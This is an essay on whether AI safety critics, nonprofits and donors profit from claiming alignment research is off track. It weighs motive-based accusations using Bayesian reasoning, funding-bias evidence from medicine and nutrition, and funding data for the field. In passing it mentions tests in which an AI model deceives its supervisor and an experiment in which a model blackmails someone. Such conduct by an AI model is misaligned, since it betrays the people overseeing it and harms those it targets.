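# Do AI safety critics and nonprofits gain from saying alignment is off track?

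## Who says alignment is off track, and who says they profit from it

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. This is difficult because developers train a very large network on examples and rewards, rather than writing out its aims line by line, and then check from the outside whether it behaves as they hoped. That works fairly well while a person can tell a good answer from a bad one, but much less well once the system knows more about the task than the person grading its answers.

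Some researchers, nonprofits and campaigners say alignment is off track, meaning the research will not be good enough by the time anyone needs it. Their opponents reply that these people profit from saying so, because it brings them donations, attention and status and keeps their programmes going.

"Off track" compares the pace of alignment research with the pace of AI capabilities. Alignment research could be going well by the standards of an ordinary science and still be off track, because capabilities are growing faster. Slow research would be enough if powerful systems were a century away. So anyone who calls alignment off track is also forecasting capabilities, at least implicitly.

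People often confuse the claim that alignment will not be solved in time with the weaker claim that it is unsolved today, or the stronger claim that it can never be solved. Few researchers in the field dispute the weaker claim. The stronger one has few outright defenders, though some pessimists doubt that even a hundred years of work would be enough. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff on the charities in this field, describes the two pioneering research institutes as holding that alignment is an extremely difficult technical problem, which stops short of calling it impossible. The difference matters in practice because an unsolved problem is a reason to fund research, while an insoluble one is a reason not to build the AI at all. The claim that alignment will not be solved in time can support either course, and it is hard to check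 because the deadline lies in the future. Campos and Schiff list this as one of the sector's particular difficulties, since some of its worries may only be borne out later and the people in it get little feedback on whether their strategy works.

### The speakers

Independent critics work for none of the AI companies, though many of them used to. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Neither a resignation nor a probability of catastrophe is quite a claim about alignment, since catastrophe could also come from misuse or war. Jan Leike came closer when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He had helped lead its alignment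 work, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". (He then joined Anthropic, so he was a critic but not an independent one for long.)

Research nonprofits use donations to study alignment. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found one, the Alignment Research Center, and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI systems reach human level, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* recounts. The Center for AI Safety organised the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

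Other groups want governments to stop, or at least suspend, the development of smarter-than-human AI. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI pays YouTube creators to close what its founder, Andrea Miotti, called a "massive awareness gap with the public". PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests. The oldest of these groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. It turned to the dangers in 2005, and after many years of alignment research it now campaigns for a halt. In the autumn of 2026, its president, Nate Soares, had planned to meet one member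 of Congress, but others kept dropping in and asking questions such as "How much time do we have?", according to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (thezvi).

These groups do not all lobby for the same thing. According to Campos and Schiff, much of the sector's policy work is on independent audits, transparency rules and export controls, all of which a government could adopt without halting AI development.

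### The charge

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the charge its best-known form on 6 June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which sorted the people calling for AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle coined the pairing in a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*, after working inside US regulatory agencies. His example was the Sunday closing laws of the American South. Baptists wanted liquor stores shut on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted them shut so they would have the customers to themselves that day. The Baptists' public arguments helped the bootleggers profit, though the two groups never had to meet. Yandle was explaining why some regulations win support and last, not judging whether alcohol is harmful.

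Andreessen used national Prohibition as his example and cast AI executives as the bootleggers, arguing that rules shutting out start-ups and open-source rivals would leave them with a protected cartel. The Baptists were the true believers in AI catastrophe, and he granted their sincerity: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." But some apparent Baptists were also bootleggers, he wrote, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets gave them salaries or grants to stoke fear of AI. Later in the essay, he described a whole profession of safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers who "are paid to be doomers".

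The further step stretches Yandle's idea a good deal. His bootlegger profits from the law, so he has a reason to want it passed. A salaried campaigner profits, if at all, from the campaign, and might need a new job once the law had passed and worked, which is a reason to keep people alarmed. Evidence for one motive is therefore no evidence for the other. Andreessen's own example was also weak. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay and sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, followed one of the links behind the claim about paid attackers. He reported that it led to researchers already employed at Stanford who had set out to study AI's benefits and dangers together, and had found many benefits and some causes for concern.

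Andreessen's essay offers two other motives. It suggests that people who build AI and warn about it may be confessing guilt to claim credit, as John von Neumann suspected Robert Oppenheimer of doing over the atomic bomb. Andreessen also says that worry about AI risk has become a Californian apocalypse cult. He concedes that attacking motives is not enough and that one must judge the arguments on their merits. He then argues that AI is math and code, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that the believers offer no testable hypothesis.

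Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, named organisations, whereas Andreessen described types. In *2023*, her year-end article for the technology site Techdirt, she told readers to "follow the money" behind that year's two open letters. She traced it mostly to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where its members estimate they will do most good. By her count, the movement had put half a billion dollars into the field. She saw a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" (x-risk is short for existential risk) behind the doomers who had become "media heroes". She later mapped hundreds of entities in the field and concluded that this is not a grassroots movement but "a top down one".

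Much of that is accurate as description. Campos and Schiff, who are not critics of the sector, also call it an elite-led project and contrast it with mass movements such as climate activism. The causal claim is harder to support, at least for the oldest part of the field. By their chronology, MIRI was working on extinction risk from 2005 with money from a small circle of private donors, and effective altruism did not have a name until 2011, so the opinion came before the large funding. Donors may still have influenced which opinions grew, but that would be a selection effect, in which they choose among people who already believe and nobody changes their mind for pay.

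David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, turned Weiss-Blatt's research into a political slogan in November 2025. He argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires in effective altruism had produced public distrust of AI in the United States. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Sacks attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, including press freedom and job security, so the gap alone supports hardly any conclusion about donors.

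### The first replies, and the charge in 2026

Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors Weiss-Blatt named, told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that some rich people agree that AI is a serious risk, and that their agreement is no argument against the claim. He is right, since a donor's belief cannot make a claim false. But part of the complaint still stands, because a hundred organisations funded by one donor do not provide a hundred independent opinions.

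Adelstein also pointed out that most people's fears were about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If donors had paid to frighten the public, they had spread the wrong fears. This was a good point in November 2025 but is weaker now. By the autumn of 2026, 64% of US voters said it was at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to polling by David Shor that thezvi reproduces. That was not far below the 80% who expected widespread job loss. thezvi attributes the change to Coxon's resignation and an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, neither of which donors paid for.

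AI safety critics also continued to face accusations. In April 2026, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) objected to a documentary for treating Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as though they had equal standing. In a report, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, described the same donor (now called Coefficient Giving) as the centre of a network funding "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the *New York Post*'s write-up and calls it deceptive. In September, The Daily Wire attacked Coxon, mocking the portrayal of him as a man who had bravely given up a lucrative career to tell the truth.

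Wojick, an adviser to the free-market group CFACT, stated the mechanism most plainly that same autumn in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*: "Raising the alarm is part of fundraising." He thinks the environmental movement works the same way: "The bigger the scare the more money you can get." His funding figures come from Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, *AI Panic*, so his article adds no new evidence. Curi's (2026) report of 14 October, *AI safety money floods into political races*, is more substantial. When Andreessen wrote, it was much harder to point to an organised lobby with money to spend on elections.

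Others say the AI companies are the ones who profit. *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* ("AI: who profits from the fear of the end of the world?"), published by the French news site Blast in the autumn of 2026, argued that this fear draws investors, lets the AI giants write the rules and distracts from lost jobs and energy use. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* also pointed to the industry. Astral Codex Ten replied that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as those inside them, so a corporate plot cannot explain the worry. thezvi added that companies hoping to spread such fears would hardly discourage their own staff from voicing them. Both replies may well be right about the companies. But the first depends on the outside experts having nothing to gain, which Weiss-Blatt and Sacks deny, so using it to clear the companies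 requires examining the critics and nonprofits first.

The accusers also have interests. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists who stand to gain from a lightly regulated industry, and Weiss-Blatt has a newsletter and a book about technology panics to sell. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, noted early on that Andreessen's firm had been among the loudest promoters of cryptocurrency before the AI boom. If having an interest were enough reason to dismiss someone's claims, the accusers' claims would have to be dismissed too.

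### Four incentives in one accusation

"They profit from it" covers at least four incentives, which work differently and leave different traces.

- Money is the one Wojick describes. A nonprofit lives on donations, donors give to problems that look grave, and so its staff have a reason to describe the problem gravely.
- Attention rewards individuals as much as organisations. A speaker who makes a mild warning and gets an interview for it may make a stronger one next time, without anyone paying a cent.
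- Commitment to a strategy binds an organisation that has told its staff and supporters that only a halt will do. Good news about alignment research would then be bad news for its plan. Andreessen and Sacks hardly touch on this.
- Identity and career lie behind Andreessen's talk of a cult and of a profession. Someone whose friends, reputation and next job all depend on one view of AI will find it expensive to change that view, even in private.

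Only the first two require the speaker to gain something new by warning that alignment is off track. The others depend on what the speaker would lose by withdrawing the warning, and they affect even entirely sincere people.

The accusers nearly always attack the warning that AI is dangerous, or the regulation that might follow from it, rather than the claim that alignment is off track. These are separate issues, because a person can think advanced AI extremely dangerous and also think that alignment research is going well. Andreessen even defines alignment differently. His essay associates the word with people worried about hate speech and misinformation, and "AI safety" with those who fear extinction. Accordingly, Gordon (2023), in *Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I*, gave most of a news report on the essay to online speech.

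For the accusation to apply to the claim that alignment is off track, an accuser has to show two things. First, the speaker must gain more from saying "the research is failing" than from saying "the danger is real and the research is working", since both messages warn of danger and can raise money. Second, that gain must have changed what the speaker says or believes, or determined which speakers the public hears. Whether the first condition holds depends on the speaker. A campaign for a halt can obviously use the news that alignment research is failing. A nonprofit that asks donors to fund alignment research has to be more careful with that news, because a donor who believes it may reasonably conclude that more research would waste money.

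## How an interest in a conclusion weakens a claim

Proving both of these things would still not show that alignment research is going well. A campaigner who needs bad news to keep her job may still be reporting it accurately. Philosophers use the term circumstantial ad hominem for treating a person's motive or circumstances, such as a salary or a membership, as a refutation of their argument. The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from.

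Most people who hear that alignment is off track cannot follow the research, so they take someone's word for it, and that person's reliability matters. As Cook points out in *Bad logic, but good statistics*, a claim from an unreliable source is more likely to be false, though it may still be true. Someone with no other evidence should trust a doctor over an accountant about medicine, then revise that trust as data come in.

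*Argument Content and Argument Source*, by Hahn, Harris and Corner, criticises traditional theories of argument for leaving out the reliability of the source, and uses probability theory to include it. Ordinary people seem to reason in roughly this way. *Because Hitler did it!*, by Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), examines a form of the ad hominem in which someone condemns an idea because Hitler favoured it. In three experiments, people's opinion of the argument depended on the factors that should matter under probability theory.

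### What a speaker's word is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for changing a probability when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, where 50% is 1 to 1 and 75% is 3 to 1:

odds after the statement = odds before it × (chance of the statement if it is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose a listener thinks it 50% likely that alignment is off track and asks Anna, a researcher. There is a 90% chance that Anna will say it is off track if it is, and a 30% chance that she will say so if it isn't, because she makes mistakes. The ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3, so if she says alignment is off track, the listener's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

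Ben runs a campaign that needs bad news. He would say "off track" 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. His ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, which leaves the listener at about 51%. Ben is more likely than Anna to raise the alarm when it is right, but his warning provides almost no evidence because he would probably have given it even if it were false.

This calculation is the same whether Ben is lying or believes every word, so the listener learns equally little either way. But his interest cannot make his testimony evidence for the opposite view. If he said "off track" every time, his ratio would be 1 and the listener would stay at 50%. The listener would drop below 50% only if Ben said it more often when it was false than when it was true, and his interest gives him no reason to do that. So if people profit from saying alignment is off track, that is a reason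 to ignore what they say, but never by itself a reason to think alignment is on track.

Additional speakers strengthen the evidence only if they judge separately. Three Annas who each looked at the research for themselves would move the listener to 27 to 1, or 96%, while three Bens would move the listener to about 54%. If two of the Annas were repeating the third, the listener should stay at 75%. The same caution applies to AI safety organisations that share one large donor.

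In practice, the listener seldom knows whether the speaker is an Anna or a Ben. If each is equally likely, hearing "off track" should bring the listener's estimate that alignment is off track to about 61%. It should also raise the listener's estimate that the speaker is a Ben, coincidentally to about 61% as well, because Bens say "off track" more often.

A speaker's interest in a conclusion does not weaken evidence that the listener can check, or an argument whose premises the listener can examine. Suppose Ben publishes a test in which an AI model deceives the person supervising it, along with everything needed to run the test again. If strangers run it and get the same result, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely that result would be if alignment were off track and how likely if it were not. It no longer depends on what Ben tends to claim.

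But Ben still chose what to publish. If he ran ten tests and released only the two that went badly, both results would be genuine but the overall picture would be misleading. "Off track" is also partly a forecast, so some of the claim will always rest on somebody's judgement, and that part deserves less weight when the person judging has an interest in the conclusion.

### Three routes from interest to claim

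An interest can affect what the public hears through deceit, motivated reasoning or a selection effect. Deceit means saying something one does not believe in order to benefit. Motivated reasoning means sincerely reaching the conclusion one has reason to want, usually by scrutinizing unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. A selection effect can occur without either, as when donors fund people who were already worried about AI.

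A critic who is lying should tell her friends something different from what she says in public. She will also not give up much for a belief she does not hold, so sacrifices for a belief are evidence against deceit. A critic engaged in motivated reasoning believes what she says, so leaked messages would only show that she is sincere. The signs of bias are in how she handles evidence. She will demand more proof of good news than of bad, or draw conclusions that are stronger than her results, and her opinion may have hardened after she received funding.

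A selection effect doesn't change anyone's views, so it is visible only across a group, in who got the grant or the interview and who left the field because nobody would fund their views. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, compare sponsorship to a megaphone. They write that Coca-Cola's funding of public health research pushed a whole field towards exercise as the answer to obesity and away from diet. This could have happened without any researcher changing their mind.

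Deceit and motivated reasoning have the same effect for the listener, which is to turn an Anna into a Ben. Selection is a harder problem. If alignment were on track, 30 in every hundred Annas would still say it was off track, and 30 people can fill many panels and opinion pages. A listener who hears only from them learns nothing about whether alignment is on track, even though they are as careful as the 70 who aren't heard.

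### What medicine and nutrition have measured

The best measurements come from medicine, where the interest is easy to identify. Most clinical trial reports declare who paid, so researchers can sort the trials by funder and compare the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes this design. In 2017, Lundh and four colleagues pooled 75 papers that used it, covering more than 8,000 trials, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.

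Studies with industry sponsors were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the sponsor's drug or device worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%), and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (19% to 51%). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

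The sponsored studies allocated and followed up patients at least as well as other studies did, and their blinding was satisfactory more often. A reader who checked the methods would therefore miss the bias. Bero and Grundy suggest that it enters through how researchers frame the question, how they actually conduct the study and how fully they report it. In six papers that compared studies' conclusions with their results, the two agreed 17% less often when industry had paid, which hints at motivated reasoning. There may be an innocent reason for some of the favorable results, since companies prefer to test products they already expect to work, but that would not explain conclusions that go beyond the results.

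Newer figures also link industry funding to results that favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

Food research has found larger effects. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, described a study by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the research than when industry had not. None of the 16 interventional studies funded only by industry found against the drink, while 7 of the other 19 did. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, however, found no significant link between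 funding and conclusions in 67 trials of additives to infant formula. Still, 32 of the 40 industry trials were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding, and with only 11 trials in the second group, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

AI safety nonprofits have no product to sell, so their more likely failing is white hat bias, a term Cope and Allison used in 2010 when writing about obesity research. *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* quotes a definition of it as the distortion of research "in the service of what may be perceived as righteous ends". The paper argues that nutrition academics gain little by siding with the food industry and risk stigma and exclusion from expert committees if they do, though it calls its account of their motives "pure guesswork".

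*The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* lists obesity, sweeteners and breastfeeding as topics where researchers have already identified white hat bias, and says the debate over ultra-processed food now shows it too. *A systematic search and qualitative review of reporting bias of lifestyle interventions* comes closer to data, finding in diabetes-prevention trials that entrenched assumptions about body weight influenced how even careful researchers interpreted their results. However, the review was qualitative and produced no rate to compare with Cochrane's 27%. Such a rate would be hard to get because trial reports declare their funders but don't identify which authors have a cause.

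### Whether a belief is a conflict of interest

Bero and Grundy argue that the growing worry about "non-financial" conflicts of interest distracts from financial ones. They begin with a 2005 case in which a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, ruled against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. The judge thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject.

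Everyone has interests, they say, but a conflict of interest has three distinguishing features. A person could in principle get rid of it, as a researcher could by selling her shares, whereas she can't get rid of her training. It pushes in a consistent direction. It can also spread well beyond one person, as sponsorship does. A desire for fame doesn't push in a consistent direction, because people can become famous on either side of most questions. Climate scientists and people who deny climate change, for example, have become equally well known. They also cite an analysis of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, from which the agency had excluded some experts for "intellectual conflicts of interest". The analysis found that every exclusion led to a decision that suited industry, and that the agency had excluded nobody for supporting a product.

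Others disagree. *Understanding "interests"* grants that researchers have studied non-financial conflicts less than financial ones, but sees growing evidence that they cause problems. *Beyond Money*, which is about doctors who refuse treatments on grounds of conscience, argues that a moral commitment may bias someone more than money would, because their integrity and their standing among people who share the commitment both depend on it. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence counts both having publicly expressed a clear opinion on the matter and holding office in an advocacy group as interests. By that standard, nearly everyone who has reached a conclusion about alignment has an interest.

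(Bero was also one of the authors of the Cochrane review, so she has an intellectual stake in the importance of financial conflicts, though on her own account that is not a conflict of interest.)

If a nonprofit's donors prefer alarming conclusions, its dependence on them has all three of Bero and Grundy's marks of a conflict of interest. The nonprofit could find other donors, the direction of the bias is predictable, and the effect reaches all its staff and everyone who reads their work. A pessimist's convictions look more like an ordinary interest. But the argument about fame is weaker than it seems. Because people can become famous on either side, fame doesn't help predict which side a newcomer will choose, but it is fairly easy to predict which way someone will lean after twenty years on one side.

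### The polio charity and the climate scientists

The history of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis can show something that clinical trials cannot, which is how an organisation responds when the problem it raises money to fight goes away. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 with his former law partner Basil O'Connor, and its March of Dimes campaign collected small donations from millions of Americans to fight polio. Rogers (2023), in *Polio Can Be Conquered*, describes polio as a minor cause of illness and death but a visible and frightening one, with epidemics that nobody could safely predict or prevent. The foundation worked to keep polio visible with poster children, film stars and, during the Korean War, military language. By 1954 it was receiving nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, although tuberculosis, heart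 disease and cancer were all bigger threats.

Then the Salk vaccine arrived, developed through research the foundation had paid for. American polio cases fell from an average of 38,700 a year in the early 1950s to 5,500 in 1957, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Basil O'Connor*. The sociologist David Sills had been studying the charity's local volunteers. *The Volunteers*, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's review of his 1957 book, singled out his discussion of what happens to an organisation that has achieved its goal. Sills predicted that the foundation would adapt, because its volunteers had already made it broader than a polio charity. It soon dropped polio from its name, moved on to more common illnesses and quarrelled with another large foundation over which of them should work on those illnesses, as Time's *Foundation Fight* reported. Ten years later, Sills wrote in his part of the encyclopedia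 entry *Voluntary Associations* that it was still thriving and now worked on birth defects.

Sociologists call this goal succession. Peter Blau, who introduced the idea, observed that an organisation that achieves its aims must find new ones to keep its members and justify its existence. The charity did outlive its purpose, which people who accuse AI nonprofits of self-interest could take as confirmation. But it survived by taking up a new cause, and it had spent $34 million on the research that made the change necessary. That was about 6% of the $560 million it raised in twenty years, so research was never the main part of its fight against polio.

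Repeating an old alarm can also hurt an organisation's chances of survival. Sills describes how the Woman's Christian Temperance Union turned to expressing moral indignation when middle-class Americans began to accept drinking, and became "an organization in retreat". The YMCA and the American Red Cross broadened their aims and grew. Sills warns that his cases are too fragmentary to show when organisations adapt.

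If the polio charity exaggerated, it exaggerated how much polio mattered compared with other diseases. It could hardly have kept doing so after 1957, because anyone could count the cases. A nonprofit that wanted to keep people alarmed about alignment would find it easier, because nobody can count cases of misalignment in systems that do not exist yet.

Sceptics have for decades accused climate scientists of exaggerating to get media attention and research money, which is almost exactly the accusation now made against AI pessimists. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues checked this in *Climate change prediction* (2013) by collecting studies that compared the forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, with what later happened. In 2001 the panel forecast that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and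 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures rose by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, which was in the upper part of the forecast range. The panel's first report overpredicted both warming and sea level, but the errors in the next three were either neutral or on the low side.

Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". They attribute it to the value scientists place on restraint, and add that a false alarm harms a scientist more than a missed one. In 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said afterwards that NASA would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the team that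 for many of the IPCC's scenarios the scientists' own best guesses were worse than what they published. Deceit would also produce a gap between private and public opinion, but here the public version was the milder one.

The comparison covers only a few kinds of forecast, and several of the studies behind it use overlapping data. One of its authors, Michael Oppenheimer, was not neutral, since he had already criticised the panel's cautious treatment of the polar ice sheets, which the paper uses as one of its two main examples. But if money and attention had been the strongest influence on these forecasts, the errors should have leaned the other way.

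Colleagues who will object can keep a scientist from exaggerating. IPCC authors have this check because they must agree a text with many other scientists, but a campaigner on television doesn't. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, described the pull a campaigner feels. He said that to win public support, scientists had to offer "scary scenarios" and barely mention their doubts, and that each of them had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest. He hoped they could be both. The climate record is therefore better evidence about alignment researchers who publish for their peers than about groups that campaign for a halt.

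### The size of the discount

Applying these findings to Anna's example gives a rough idea of how much an interest should count. Suppose her employer's need for donations raises her rate of false alarms by the 27% that Cochrane found for results in medicine, from 30% to about 38%. When she says "off track", the listener's confidence that she is right then reaches 70% instead of 75%. The research on drinks implies a larger discount. If an interest multiplies Anna's odds of raising the alarm by four, whether or not alignment is off track, the listener's confidence reaches 61%, and if it multiplies them by eight, 56%.

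This discount comes from fields where someone has a product to sell, so it should be applied here with caution. It probably understates the problem in one respect, because a trial's protocol and table of results limit what its authors can claim, while forecasts about alignment are much less constrained. If a nonprofit's donors want alarm and it gives no evidence for its forecast, something near 56% or 61% seems fairer than 70%. For a researcher who has to convince sceptical colleagues that her pessimism is justified, the climate record is a reason to apply a smaller discount, or perhaps none.

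The listener stays above Ben's 51% with each of these figures. An accuser who wants people to disregard a particular pessimist altogether needs evidence about that pessimist, such as a record of raising the same alarm whatever the research showed.

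## Donations and what donors will pay to hear

The discounts for Anna were based on the assumption that her employer's funders want to hear bad news. That assumption can be checked, because a few donors provide most of the money in AI safety and how they choose what to fund is fairly well known.

### Who pays

The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It started a programme on AI risk in 2016 under Holden Karnofsky, and by 2023 it had made $330 million in grants to the field, according to Campos and Schiff. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the figure for 2024 alone at $168 million, covering technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people to work on the problem).

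AI is only part of what Coefficient Giving funds. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of funders posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the group's total giving in 2025 at around $1 billion. The group also depends less on one couple than it used to. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than double the year before.

Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. Elon Musk had given the same institute $10 million in 2015.

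Newer funders are growing quickly. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026. The running total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. That increase, Macroscopic's planned donations and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants add up to about $300 million, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy gave the field in its first seven years. This sum is rough because plans can change and a grant that passes through two funders may be counted twice.

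### The billion-dollar figure

Weiss-Blatt's estimate of the money behind AI pessimism had grown from half a billion dollars to more than $1 billion by November 2025, when Sacks took up her research. According to Roytburg, the figure covers money that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had put into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

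The total is plausible. Open Philanthropy's $330 million and its $168 million for 2024 add up to $498 million, excluding 2025 and any policy grants in 2024. Buterin's gift could account for much of the rest, depending on whether the tokens are valued at their price on the day of the gift or at what the institute received for them.

But Sacks called it "propaganda money", and the total includes money for every purpose. Roytburg doesn't break it down by type of work, and only a partial breakdown is possible from the public figures.

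- Technical research and training account for most of the money that is easy to trace, including most or all of the $168 million for 2024. If the billion covers all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, it also includes $30 million that went to OpenAI, which is hardly a doomer organisation.
- Evaluation, which means testing what AI models can do, is smaller. METR, probably the best-known nonprofit evaluator, took in $13.6 million in 2024.
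- Policy work grew rapidly after 2023, when, as Campos and Schiff describe, the big funders moved a large part of their attention to it. They give no separate total.
- Halt advocacy is the smallest of the four as far as anyone can see from outside, with MIRI reporting revenue of about $1.5 million in 2024. The Future of Life Institute is much richer but hard to classify, since it called for a pause and also pays for research and ordinary policy work.

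Weiss-Blatt could reply that these categories overlap. A research group that publishes an experiment in which a model blackmails someone has done technical work and frightened the public at the same time. That is a fair point, so nobody can tell from the stated purposes of the grants how much alarm the billion dollars bought. But Sacks still has no evidence that donors were paying for alarm.

Andreessen's side of the argument has money as well. AI companies, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and similar groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of that came from Anthropic, which wants more regulation, but much came from people who want less, including Andreessen.

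### What a gift buys

Wojick's rule, that a bigger scare brings in more money, treats donors as people who pay in proportion to their fear. Many small donors may well give like that. The donors who dominate AI safety say they do something else, which is to estimate how much difference their money will make:

value of a gift = stakes × (chance of success with the gift − chance of success without it)

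The stakes are how much it matters whether the problem gets solved. The part in brackets is what the gift changes, which Campos and Schiff explain with a researcher called Alice. If Alice receives a grant, it buys only the difference between her discoveries and what would have happened otherwise. Without the grant to Alice, the money might have gone to Bob, or ten other teams might have found the same thing. Campos and Schiff describe this reasoning as central to effective altruism.

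Suppose a donor has $10 million to give and thinks that solving a problem would be worth $100 billion. Suppose also that $10 million of research raises the odds of success by a tenth, whatever they were before. If the chance of success starts at 50%, the gift raises the odds to 1.1 to 1, or a 52.4% chance. Other starting points give very different results.

| State of the problem | Chance without the gift | Chance with it | Value of the gift |
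|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved | 95% | 95.4% | $430 million |
| Open | 50% | 52.4% | $2.4 billion |
| Off track | 20% | 21.6% | $1.6 billion |
| Hopeless | 1% | 1.1% | $100 million |

The stakes are so high that each of these gifts is worth more than it costs, so a pessimist can truthfully tell a donor that even a 1% chance is worth paying for. But a donor who can spend the $10 million only once should spend it on the open problem, where it does more than five times as much good as on the nearly solved one and 24 times as much as on the hopeless one.

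So a fundraiser for alignment research has reason to call the problem open even if she privately thinks it is 95% solved or hopeless. She gains a great deal in the first case and even more in the second. Calling alignment off track lowers the gift's value by about a third compared with calling it open, which she might accept if the claim makes donors feel the problem is urgent. Calling it hopeless removes nearly all of that value.

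The formula also supports part of Wojick's argument. Doubling the stakes doubles every figure in the last column, so a nonprofit has a financial reason to exaggerate how bad an AI catastrophe would be, however the research is going. Once the problem is clearly unsolved, though, it has no such reason to exaggerate how badly alignment research is failing.

Campaigns for a halt are different because they don't ask donors to pay for alignment research. Suppose alignment has a 1% chance of success and a campaign has a 5% chance of winning a halt that would prevent the same catastrophe. If $10 million would raise the odds of either by a tenth, the campaign's chance would rise to about 5.5%, and the gift would be nearly five times as valuable there as in research. The campaigner therefore benefits when donors believe alignment is hopeless, as long as they think a halt is possible and their money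 can make it more likely.

The last row of the example may be too generous. It should be zero if money can't raise the odds of solving a hopeless problem at all. But money may also achieve more than usual on a problem that everyone else has neglected, because the first researcher can try the easiest ideas. A donor who thinks pessimists have neglected a promising approach could then reasonably fund it even if it is very unlikely to work.

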